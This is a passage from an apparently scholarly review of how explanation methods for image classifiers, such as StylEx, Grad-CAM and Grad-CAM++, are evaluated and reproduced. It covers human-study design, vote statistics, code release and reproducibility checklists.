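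Lang and colleagues tried two ways of training. One always feeds the generator encoded photographs, and the other alternates these with random vectors. Van de Geijn and colleagues could not establish which one produced the published results. They tried both, and only the first converged. They also used a Wasserstein adversarial loss, although Lang and colleagues specify a logistic one.

The training code would have resolved these questions, but Lang's team could not release it because of internal dependencies at Google. Training one model had taken them about a week on eight graphics cards, so finding the missing settings by trial and error would take a lot of computing time.

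### Two reimplementations

Van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the networks in PyTorch and copied in the weights of the released model, which explains a classifier of perceived age. This took some investigation because PyTorch and the original library, TensorFlow, pad images differently in some layers. The rebuilt model had the same top four attributes as the original: skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. It gave 39% for one probability that the original paper reports as 17%. The released notebook also gives 39%, so the copying didn't cause the difference.

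This confirms that the search works on a trained model, but it doesn't test the training. The team did train a model from scratch on handwritten eights and nines, but the classifier it used turned out to label every image an eight. The classifier loss therefore had no effect, because the original and rebuilt images got the same output whatever the generator did. The team acknowledges that it had in effect trained without a classifier.

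Van der Vleuten and colleagues also reimplemented StylEx in PyTorch, trained models on three datasets at reduced resolution, ran the user study and the flipped-decision test on these models, and published additional details of the training procedure. Their results support the original claims, though people could identify the attributes only "to a certain degree". They warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones because their images had much lower resolution and poorer quality.

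### The user studies side by side

The original study had two parts, with different participants. In the matching part, people saw two animations of one attribute on the left. On the right, they saw one animation of the same attribute and one of a different attribute, and had to pick the one that matched those on the left. Lang and colleagues measured the share of correct answers, which would be 0.5 with guessing. A high score requires each attribute to look different from the others (distinctness) and similar from image to image (coherence).

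In the naming part, participants saw four animations of a single attribute and described the most prominent change in one to four words. Lang and colleagues looked at whether people chose the same word. They used only faces and pets because lay participants are more likely to have words for them.

Van de Geijn and colleagues set both tasks again:

| | Lang and colleagues | van de Geijn and colleagues |
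|---|---|---|
| Participants | number not given in the main text | 30 in each part |
| Animations for matching | top six attributes from their own models | gender: six from the rebuilt model; age: four from the original supplement |
| Correct matches, perceived gender | 0.96 ± 0.047 | 0.94 ± 0.031 |
| Correct matches, perceived age | 0.983 ± 0.037 | 0.978 ± 0.025 |
| Correct matches, cats and dogs | 0.933 ± 0.05 | not repeated |
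| Correct matches, plant leaves | 0.916 ± 0.068 | not repeated |
| Animations for naming | their own | a mixture of both teams' |
| Agreement in naming | all attributes but one had a word that everyone used | the most common word came from 30% to 93% of participants |

The matching scores agree closely. If each of the 30 participants judged six gender attributes once, the difference between 0.94 and 0.96 is about four answers out of 180. For perceived age, people in both studies judged the original team's animations, so the repeat shows that the result doesn't depend on who took part, but it could not have exposed a problem with how StylEx produces attributes.

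The naming results match the original study less closely than van de Geijn and colleagues suggest. They write that a majority used the same word for every attribute except skin colour, but in their table only 30% of participants used the most common word for another attribute, "tooth". In the original study, nearly every attribute had a word that all participants used, but none did among the 30 people in the repeat.

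The number of participants could account for that difference. If each person independently has a 90% chance of writing "eyebrow", ten people will all write it 35% of the time, but 30 people will do so 4% of the time. A finding that everyone used the same word is therefore hard to interpret without the number of participants. Agreement also depends on which words are counted as the same. For the skin attribute, 37% wrote "bright" and 27% wrote "light", so counting these as one word could raise the agreement to as much as 64%, which would be a majority.

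Small, blurry images are the most obvious reason for the weaker recognition in van der Vleuten and colleagues' study, since a change in eyebrow thickness may cover only a pixel or two. But the participants also differed from those in the original study, so the results can't separate the effect of a poorer model from that of less attentive or less practised viewers. Showing the same people both the original and the new animations would have separated the two.

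The matching score also depends on which attributes a question pairs, because telling glasses from an open mouth is easy while telling eye colour from eyelashes is hard. To repeat the study exactly, a second team needs the animations, the pairings, the instructions, the number of participants, the recruitment method, and the rule for counting words as the same. Lang and colleagues helped by publishing animations and the participants' full answers in their supplement. The full answers are especially useful because another team can score them again under its own rule.

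### Whether the attributes change the decision

Both parts of the study measure what people see. They don't measure which explanation people prefer, as votes between heatmaps do, or whether an explanation helps people with a task. High agreement shows that different people see the same attribute in the animations, but the classifier might hardly use that attribute.

In the original study, Lang and colleagues compared StylEx with Wu and colleagues' earlier method of selecting style coordinates, applied to an ordinary StyleGAN2. On plant leaves, people matched the earlier method's attributes correctly 91% of the time, almost as often as those of StylEx. But changing up to ten of these attributes altered the classifier's decision between "healthy" and "sick" for only 14.6% of images, compared with 91.2% for StylEx.

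Those percentages come from a separate test, in which Lang and colleagues took 1,000 random images and counted how many changed class when they altered up to ten attributes:

| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx trained without the classifier | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Plant leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
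| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |

Including the classifier in the training, the main innovation of StylEx, made a large difference for leaves and retinal scans but almost none for faces. The released model that van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt explains perceived age, where an ordinary generator does nearly as well, so their successful check provides little evidence about the value of that innovation.

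For cats and dogs, people matched 93.3% of the attributes correctly, but changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the classifier's decisions. Lang and colleagues had to change 40 to flip 94%, which they explain by the large visual differences between the two animals.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues found that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose with the number of attributes they changed. The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a higher value means a worse match. Some of the increase may be harmless, since adding glasses to every face makes a set of images unlike the real one even if each face looks perfect. But if the images also become less realistic, the classifier's prediction may flip partly because the images are unlike anything it was trained on.

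The flip test shows that changing the coordinates affects the classifier, but not whether the feature people named is responsible. Suppose a coordinate adds glasses and also smooths the skin around the eyes. Everyone would write "glasses", but the missing wrinkles could be flipping the decision. Photographs of the same people with and without real glasses would help separate the two. Even if glasses were the cause, that would be a fact about the classifier and not about age. Lang and colleagues stress this and suggest using StylEx to find such biases.

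## Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++: what votes on heatmaps can support

Participants in the matching part of the StylEx studies could answer incorrectly, but a person who says which of two heatmaps they prefer can't be wrong. Researchers who conclude anything beyond the preference therefore have to justify that step. Selvaraju and colleagues supported Grad-CAM with two human studies whose questions had correct answers. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues asked people for a preference and interpreted it as trust in the classifier.

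### The human studies of Grad-CAM

Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, the variant that later failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The classifiers were VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, both trained further on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs of everyday objects.

For the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with exactly two kinds of object and made separate heatmaps for each kind. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which of the two objects each heatmap depicted. The study covered 90 image-object pairs, with four types of heatmap for each.

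The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided back-propagation. (The paper also gives 61.23% for DeconvNet combined with Grad-CAM but ranks Guided Grad-CAM as the best of the four, so one of these figures may be a misprint.) Even with the best heatmaps, the workers were wrong almost four times in ten. If they could choose only between the two objects, guessing would give 50%, so guided back-propagation did not help them.

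This result supports the claim that Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for different classes easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the highlighted areas. A program that found the named object and outlined it, without using the classifier, would probably have scored higher than any of the four.

In the second study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people recognise the better classifier. VGG-16 scored 79.09% on a standard accuracy measure, and AlexNet scored 69.20%. The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. They showed 54 workers a heatmap from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average score was 1.00 with guided back-propagation and 1.27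 with Guided Grad-CAM.

The workers chose correctly, but this is weak evidence that they recognised reliability, because the study included only one pair of networks. Anyone who preferred VGG-16's heatmaps for any reason would have chosen correctly. AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time and VGG-16's moves them one, so VGG-16's heatmaps may simply have looked finer. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed more pairs, including some in which the less accurate network produced the finer heatmaps.

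Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, without human judges. They covered patches in 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed, and compared those changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided back-propagation. These correlations are low, but they do measure how well the heatmaps agree with the classifier's behaviour.

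### The Grad-CAM++ vote

Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to fix two faults in Grad-CAM. It often marks only part of an object, and it can miss some objects when an image contains several of the same class. They trace both faults to the way Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole feature map. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells respond to different parts of an image, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. If the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts fade. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

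$$w_k^c=\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

As in Grad-CAM, $Y^c$ is the class score and $A^k$ is the feature map. The coefficients $\alpha$ compensate for the size of the active area. In the example, each active cell gets a coefficient of 1 divided by the number of active cells in its map, so all three maps have a weight of 1. The small parts then appear as bright as the large one.

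For the human study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used all 250 validation images from five ImageNet classes (50 per class). They made two versions of each image, one multiplied by its Grad-CAM heatmap and the other by its Grad-CAM++ heatmap, so that areas with low heatmap values appeared darker. They showed both versions to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning, told them the class, and asked which version "best described the object". The participants didn't know which method produced which version and could also answer "same".

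Each image was worth one point, divided according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and "same" received 84.23. With 13 votes per image, this corresponds to 1,426 votes for Grad-CAM++, 729 for Grad-CAM and 1,095 for "same". Grad-CAM++ won 44% of all votes, or 66% excluding "same" votes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this strong evidence that their method helps people locate objects and "thus invokes greater trust in the model".

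### Why the votes don't measure trust

A faithful heatmap can lose such a vote for the same reason that the heatmap of the road scores badly in Petsiuk and colleagues' car example. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, people asked to choose the map that best describes the boat will still prefer one that marks the hull, especially if they follow the instructions carefully.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. They used 250 images of each from a search engine, and the network scored only 82% on new images. The Grad-CAM heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to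 90%. If people had voted on which heatmap best described a doctor, they might have preferred one that marked a stethoscope to the one that revealed the problem.

In the Grad-CAM++ study, both methods explained the same predictions from the same VGG-16. If one method's heatmaps make people trust the network more, the difference can't reflect the network's quality. The earlier Grad-CAM study at least compared two networks of different quality, so people's trust could be checked against which network was better.

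Chattopadhyay and colleagues also chose the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, with F1 scores (which combine missed objects and false alarms) above 0.94. People had good reason to trust its predictions on these classes, so the study could not show whether Grad-CAM++ would also make them trust wrong predictions.

The wording of the question probably favoured Grad-CAM++ as well. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps cover more of the object, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that Grad-CAM heatmaps usually have lower values. They multiplied the photograph by the heatmap, so the Grad-CAM version would often have been darker. A brighter picture that shows more of a snake describes the snake better, regardless of which parts of the photograph the classifier used.

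The automatic test in the Grad-CAM++ paper has a similar weakness. The researchers ran VGG-16 on the darkened photographs and found that the class probability fell by 36.84% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.56% with Grad-CAM. But a heatmap that kept the entire photograph would have caused no drop. To find out whether Grad-CAM++ marks better areas or just larger ones, they would have had to compare heatmaps of equal total brightness.

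### What 13 raters can show

With so few raters, a clear majority on one image can easily arise by chance. Suppose there is no "same" option, and 9 people choose Grad-CAM++ while 4 choose Grad-CAM. If they were all tossing coins, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

$$2\times\frac{1}{2^{13}}\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}=\frac{2186}{8192}\approx 0.27$$

Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05, which here requires a split of at least 11 to 2. The vote on the average image was less decisive than 9 to 4, with about six votes for Grad-CAM++, three for Grad-CAM and four for "same". If the "same" votes are left out, coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about half the time.

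Adding up the votes on all 250 images doesn't solve this, because the votes aren't independent. The same 13 people cast all of them, and a person who likes large highlighted areas likes them in every image. If the 2,155 votes that expressed a preference were independent, chance couldn't plausibly explain a result of 1,426 to 729. But in the extreme case where nine people always chose the larger area and four always the smaller, the total would be 2,250 to 1,000, and the study would contain only 13 independent observations. A split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur by chance with probability 0.27.

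Statisticians correct for such repetition by calculating an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of votes, $m$ is the number per person (about 166 here), and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's votes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 2,155 votes are equivalent to about 123 independent votes, and a share of 66% is still clearly above half. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 26, and the 66% could be due to chance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report only the totals, which are not enough to estimate $\rho$. A 13-row table of votes by person would have settled the question.

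The images aren't independent either. They come from five classes, so a preference that holds for 50 similar photographs of a snake might not hold for furniture.

### Examples that authors choose

Many papers support their method with a few heatmaps that the authors picked. Suppose a new method and an existing one each give the more convincing heatmap on half of all images. The chance that five random images all favour the new method is 1 in 32. But an author who looks at 100 images can expect about 50 that favour it, and can print any five of them. These examples show that the method sometimes works well, but not how often. To judge that, readers need to know how many images the author looked at and how the author chose which to print.

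Even choosing examples at random doesn't prevent confirmation bias, which here means accepting a heatmap because it marks what a person would have looked at. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* illustrates this with the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, which presented a few images and stated that its method was better than the plain gradient at "reflecting distinctive features of the input image". The textbook objects that the heatmaps may outline objects more clearly without showing more accurately what the network used. The 2017 paper also describes it as intuitive that a translation program's "morgen" depended mostly on "morning". A human translator would agree, but the program could have relied on another word.

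An unexpected heatmap is just as hard to interpret, because a reader can't tell by looking at it whether the fault is in the explanation method or the classifier. The overlap scores for LICO had the same limitation. The textbook also notes that standards have changed since 2017 and researchers now expect measurements as well as examples.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes the same habit in research on text classifiers and also cites the Integrated Gradients paper. *AttributionLab* (2023) agrees that judging by intuition leads to confirmation bias but still considers human inspection useful for debugging. The case of the doctors and nurses supports this. Inspecting the heatmaps gave the researchers a hypothesis, and the evidence came from checking the training data, changing it and measuring the new accuracy.

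*Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) suggests that trust in an explanation can be a poor guide to its faithfulness. Twenty participants looked at 14 explanations that showed only the decisive parts of an image, selected by either LIME or a person. They gave the human selections 79% higher trust ratings, although a person choosing parts by eye can't see what happens inside the network. This was a pilot study, so the exact percentage means little.

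### Whether preference predicts performance

Votes could replace longer experiments if people made better decisions with the explanations they preferred. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgments with either four similar plates of known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Neither explanation is a heatmap, so the experiment is evidence about ratings in general, not about Grad-CAM in particular.

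In the first experiment, 183 people had to predict what the system would decide, and 62% preferred the similar plates. In the second, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw the system's advice with both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. The preference reversed because the task was different.

People preferred the ingredient lists, but when the system was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with them, compared with 63% with the similar plates. When the system was right, they scored 81% with the ingredient lists and 78% with the similar plates, a difference that could be chance. Average scores across all the questions would have hidden the problem, since they were roughly 73% for the ingredient lists and 74% for the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

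They suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People who must predict the system's answer have to study the explanation, so they prefer the easier kind. People who only want to answer correctly can skip it and accept the advice, and a list of ingredients may make the system look competent. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

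Explanations still had some value. People scored 46% without any advice, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and an explanation.

### Heatmaps in decision tasks

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a comparable test with real heatmaps. They showed 320 people without special training an image, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it, and the network's confidence. The participants decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap or an extremal perturbation, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier.

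| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the differences among the three kinds of heatmap could be due to chance. Grad-CAM barely helped people, about as much as a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations or similar images than with no explanation.

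These percentages come from an unusually hard set of images. The network had mislabelled two thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered the images to fool it. Someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, better than any group on the dog breeds. For a more realistic estimate, Nguyen and colleagues used only the unaltered images and weighted them by how often each type occurs. On ImageNet, the classifier alone then reached 80.79%, people who saw only its confidence reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. Heatmaps can therefore help with ordinary photographs, but the conspicuous-object heatmap also helped, so the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

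The study also tested whether heatmaps that fit the object better lead to better decisions. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between three measures of fit and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For extremal perturbations, and for both methods on dog breeds, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. The Grad-CAM++ vote favored heatmaps that describe the object well, but in this experiment that quality was a poor predictor of whether a heatmap would help.

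*HIVE* (2021), a set of tests for visual explanations, covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. In studies with nearly 1,000 participants, it found that explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and that people had trouble using the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* gets unreliable answers because it makes participants rate vague qualities on fine scales. It also objects that, for classifiers that compare an image with stored examples, the tests hide the scores that the classifier uses, but this doesn't apply to Grad-CAM. The critics were proposing their own test, so they had a reason to stress these faults.

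### Predicting what the classifier will do

In a decision task, people can do well by knowing about dogs and ignoring the heatmap. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested more directly whether heatmaps help people understand a classifier. Their experiments had 1,150 participants. In two of the three tasks, people studied some images along with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, and then had to predict its output for new images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the score for a group that has studied $K$ examples as

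$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\text{accuracy after studying } K \text{ examples with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after studying them without heatmaps}}$$

If people predict 60% of the outputs correctly without heatmaps and 75% with them, the score is 1.25. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case people try harder whenever they get an explanation.

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. All the methods beat the control, and Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion did especially well. In the second task, people used the classifier's heatmaps to learn to identify leaves themselves. SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients helped most, and Grad-CAM helped less. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabelled, and no method helped.

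The husky task is the closest to the boat example. The heatmaps that helped people in the husky task revealed the background, so they would have done badly in a vote on which heatmap best described a husky. The third task shows that heatmaps don't help people detect every kind of error. A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on snow, but it may look normal if the network focuses on the right dog and predicts the wrong breed.

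Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured ratings and performance in the same people. They assigned 166 graduates in information technology to see Grad-CAM, guided back-propagation or LIME heatmaps for a ResNet-50. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three images with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right on that class, and predicted which of six other images it would classify correctly.

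Trust and satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, but performance did. Estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided back-propagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM therefore helped most, although the ratings didn't show this and guided back-propagation had the best values on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion.

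Grad-CAM's advantage is small. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the heatmaps helped. On the six extra images, people were wrong 37% of the time even with Grad-CAM. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so if the images were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

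Kares and colleagues contrast their trust results with an earlier study in which 20 people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. One difference is that each participant in the Kares study saw only one method and rated it on several questions. When people see two heatmaps side by side, they may notice a difference that would not affect their trust if they saw only one. The Grad-CAM++ vote was also a side-by-side comparison. Kares and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Rong and colleagues, in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a random one found a gain in trust.

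### When plausibility is the right target

One argument for human ratings is that explanations are for people, so even a perfectly faithful heatmap is useless if nobody can read it. The experiment by Colin and colleagues supports this argument. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, automatic faithfulness scores didn't predict which heatmaps helped people, and in the husky and leaf tasks the relationship was negative. Deletion scores therefore can't replace human studies, and votes can't replace deletion scores.

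It is fair to test plausibility if that is what a paper claims. If Chattopadhyay and colleagues had claimed only that people think Grad-CAM++ depicts the object better, the vote would have been the right kind of evidence, though it had few raters. People can use an attribute found by StylEx only if they can recognise it, so it makes sense to test whether they do.

Trust is harder to evaluate because more trust isn't always better. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. If these people had voted for the most trustworthy explanation, they would have chosen the misleading ones. To show that an explanation improves trust, researchers have to include wrong predictions and check that people trust these less.

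To vote fairly, people also need to know which question the heatmap is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers still don't agree on what saliency maps are for. A user may want to know why the classifier chose "husky", why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", or why it detected a dog at all. Fur texture could matter for the second question and be irrelevant to the third. Two people who vote for different heatmaps may therefore both be right, because they may be answering different questions.

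Each kind of human evidence supports a different claim:

| Evidence | Example | Claim it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's inspection | Heatmaps that marked the faces of doctors and nurses | The classifier may be relying on this feature, which is worth testing | How often the method works, or whether the classifier used the marked area |
| Preference vote | 13 people comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ | These people find one heatmap a better answer to the question they were given | Faithfulness, justified trust or usefulness |
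| Prediction task | Guessing a classifier's output, as in Colin and colleagues | The explanation helps people anticipate this classifier | Whether people would use the explanation when making their own decisions |
| Decision task | Accepting or rejecting a label, as in Nguyen and colleagues | The explanation helps these users with this task and this mix of errors | Faithfulness, since a heatmap that ignores the classifier can help too |

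## Released code and fuller reporting: what they repair

A table of votes by person would have shown how far the Grad-CAM++ result depended on a few people, and a training script would have settled most of the open questions about StylEx. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues estimated how much releasing such material helps reproducibility in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). Their study covers AI research in general and tested papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016.

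### Twenty-two papers, 40 hours each

The team took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of the three years. Eight needed data or hardware the team could not get, which left 22. For each of these, the team spent at most 40 hours trying to repeat the experiments and never contacted the original authors. A paper counted as a success if every experiment the team completed gave the same result or supported the same conclusion, and as a partial success if only some did.

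| Published with the paper | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | At least partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| Data and code | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86% |

The text once gives the first share as "five out of ten", but 33% is five out of 15. The list of individual papers also labels only five of the seven papers with code as at least partly reproduced. A 2014 paper on hyperspectral images is listed as a failure, even though every experiment the team completed on it succeeded. By the team's own definition, six out of seven is correct.

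Few papers were tested, so the success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 58% for papers with data only and 49% to 97% for papers with data and code. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise about 6% of the time. The bar for success was also low, since one paper passed with only one of ten experiments completed.

Code may have helped mainly by saving time. Of the ten data-only papers that the team could not reproduce, seven reached the 40-hour limit. One of these was Zeiler and Fergus's paper introducing the covering-patch method, and the team completed none of its 20 experiments. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways. Edward Raff had earlier tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without their code and succeeded with 63.5%. Gundersen and colleagues point out that he worked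 for several years on a narrower range of methods, so success depends partly on who tries and for how long.

The team recorded 69 problems, of which 24 were ambiguous descriptions: five of the method, seven of the experiment and 12 of the implementation. Problems with data were most clearly associated with failed reproductions. The team reproduced none of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, and none of the four that did not describe how they split the data. Missing hyperparameters seemed less harmful, as only about a third of the six papers with that problem failed.

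The study's finding that poorly documented code does little harm may not carry over to saliency maps. A team can adjust a missing learning rate until its accuracy matches the published figure, but it has no such check for a missing noise level. The finding is also weak because it rests almost entirely on the seven papers that shared code, only one of which failed.

### What code leaves unsettled

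Released code is a good way to recover the values used in an experiment. It would have exposed the wrong perturbation limit in *Why Not Other Classes?* at once. But if the code differs from the paper, as it does for LICO's optimal-transport loss, a second team still has to find out which version produced the results.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe further gaps from their own experience but do not count how often they occur. Published code may omit steps that raised the reported score, such as averaging predictions over several altered copies of each test image. Authors may have trained a model several times and kept the best run. The code may also contain a mistake, such as training on test images, that is not apparent from the paper.

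Some released code doesn't run. Gundersen and colleagues cite three surveys from 2016 to 2022 in which researchers who tried to run published experiments could repeat 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies.

Hicsonmez and colleagues did count how many papers have code. They downloaded 55,377 papers from the 2021 to 2025 editions of five leading conferences and had a language model find and inspect each paper's repository. They report that the share with training or test code fell markedly at all five in 2025. Their counts don't support this, although the share with training code did fall everywhere:

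| Conference | Any code, previous edition | Any code, 2025 | Training code, previous edition | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.3% | 38.7% |
| ICCV | 48.0% | 41.0% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| ICLR | 53.0% | 53.0% | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| ICML | 44.1% | 44.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 51.0% | 49.3% | 47.2% | 36.4% |

The previous edition of each conference was in 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years. The drop at NeurIPS is uncertain because 41% of the detected links failed to download in 2025, up from 25% in 2024. The researchers adjusted the language model's instructions until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers, but they had no second sample to measure its errors. If the decline in training code is real, it affects methods like LICO and StylEx most, because they require a second team to train a network.

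### Checking logs and scores

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will make code compulsory, so they propose two lighter checks. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, which record settings, losses and final scores. They would also submit their model's raw outputs and a short script that computes the published scores from them. Reviewers would check both, and the conference would publish a rating from consistent to inconsistent. Authors with a good reason, such as private data, could ask for an exemption. In a trial with five reviewers, checking a short script took about five minutes, and checking a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

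For a deletion score, the raw outputs would be the class probabilities after each batch of pixels is removed. A reviewer who recomputed the area under the curve would catch an arithmetic error, but would not learn what colour replaced the removed pixels or whether the heatmap was computed from a logit. The proposal would help explanation papers more if authors also had to submit their heatmaps as numbers. Eriksson and colleagues could then have redrawn the published heatmaps in their own colours and checked whether the difference came from how they were drawn.

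Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that authors can forge logs and outputs, and add only that forged files would make misconduct harder to excuse. In response to proposals to require code instead, they argue that reviewers hardly use it. Of 74 submissions they handled as area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, 16 included code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 submissions mentioned the code, and both merely praised the effort.

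Others argue that sharing code already benefits researchers, since papers with code receive more than twice as many citations on average. That is only a correlation, and even with this incentive, not much more than half of papers include code. Chris Drummond, whom they also cite, denies that reproducibility is essential to science and fears that such rules would make acceptance depend on narrow technical criteria. His objection partly applies to saliency maps, because a repeatable heatmap can still be unfaithful to the model.

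### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS rejects papers that lack its checklist, but answering "No" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection. In Question 4 of the NeurIPS 2026 template, authors state whether their paper discloses "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results" to the extent that it affects the main claims, even if they don't release code. In Question 6, they state whether the paper gives all training and test details, such as data splits, hyperparameters and the type of optimiser.

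Read strictly, question 4 covers which output the authors differentiated whenever that choice affects a main claim. But authors can still answer "Yes" without reporting it. They may believe that "the gradient of the class score" is a complete description, and nothing in the questions or guidelines prompts them to say whether they mean the logit or the probability. A heatmap that only illustrates a paper about something else may not count as a main result.

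The checklist covers human studies a little better. Question 14 asks for the full instructions given to participants, which would include the wording of the Grad-CAM++ vote. It doesn't ask for each participant's votes.

Code remains optional. NeurIPS's *Code and Data Submission Guidelines* "strongly encourage" authors to submit it, but "No" is an acceptable answer to question 5. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* sets a broader standard, calling for an exact specification of data and tools. Version 2.0 of the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* has separate checklists for the paper and its code. This division suits explanation methods because readers need to know the target output to interpret a heatmap, even if they never run the code. A checklist for explanation papers could include a question about which number the authors differentiated and with respect to what.

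### Shared libraries and their defaults

Researchers no longer have to write each explanation method themselves. *Captum* (2020) introduced a library of methods for PyTorch. Zennit, also for PyTorch, specialises in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its developers explain in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) that applying the recommended LRP rules to each type of layer takes a lot of extra work in Captum. Quantus supplies 36 measures for evaluating explanations.

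Two teams that use the same version of a library with the same settings avoid the small differences that arise between separate reimplementations. Naming the version also makes a paper easier to repeat, because a second team can look up any setting the paper left at its default. *Feature salience* (2026), for example, reports using Captum 0.7.0 with default values for most of its methods. Naming only Captum would leave the version unknown. Naming only Quantus would also leave it unclear which library supplied the explanation method, since Quantus takes its 26 methods from Captum, Zennit and a third library, according to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*. That review also found that the same method can give substantially different explanations in different libraries.

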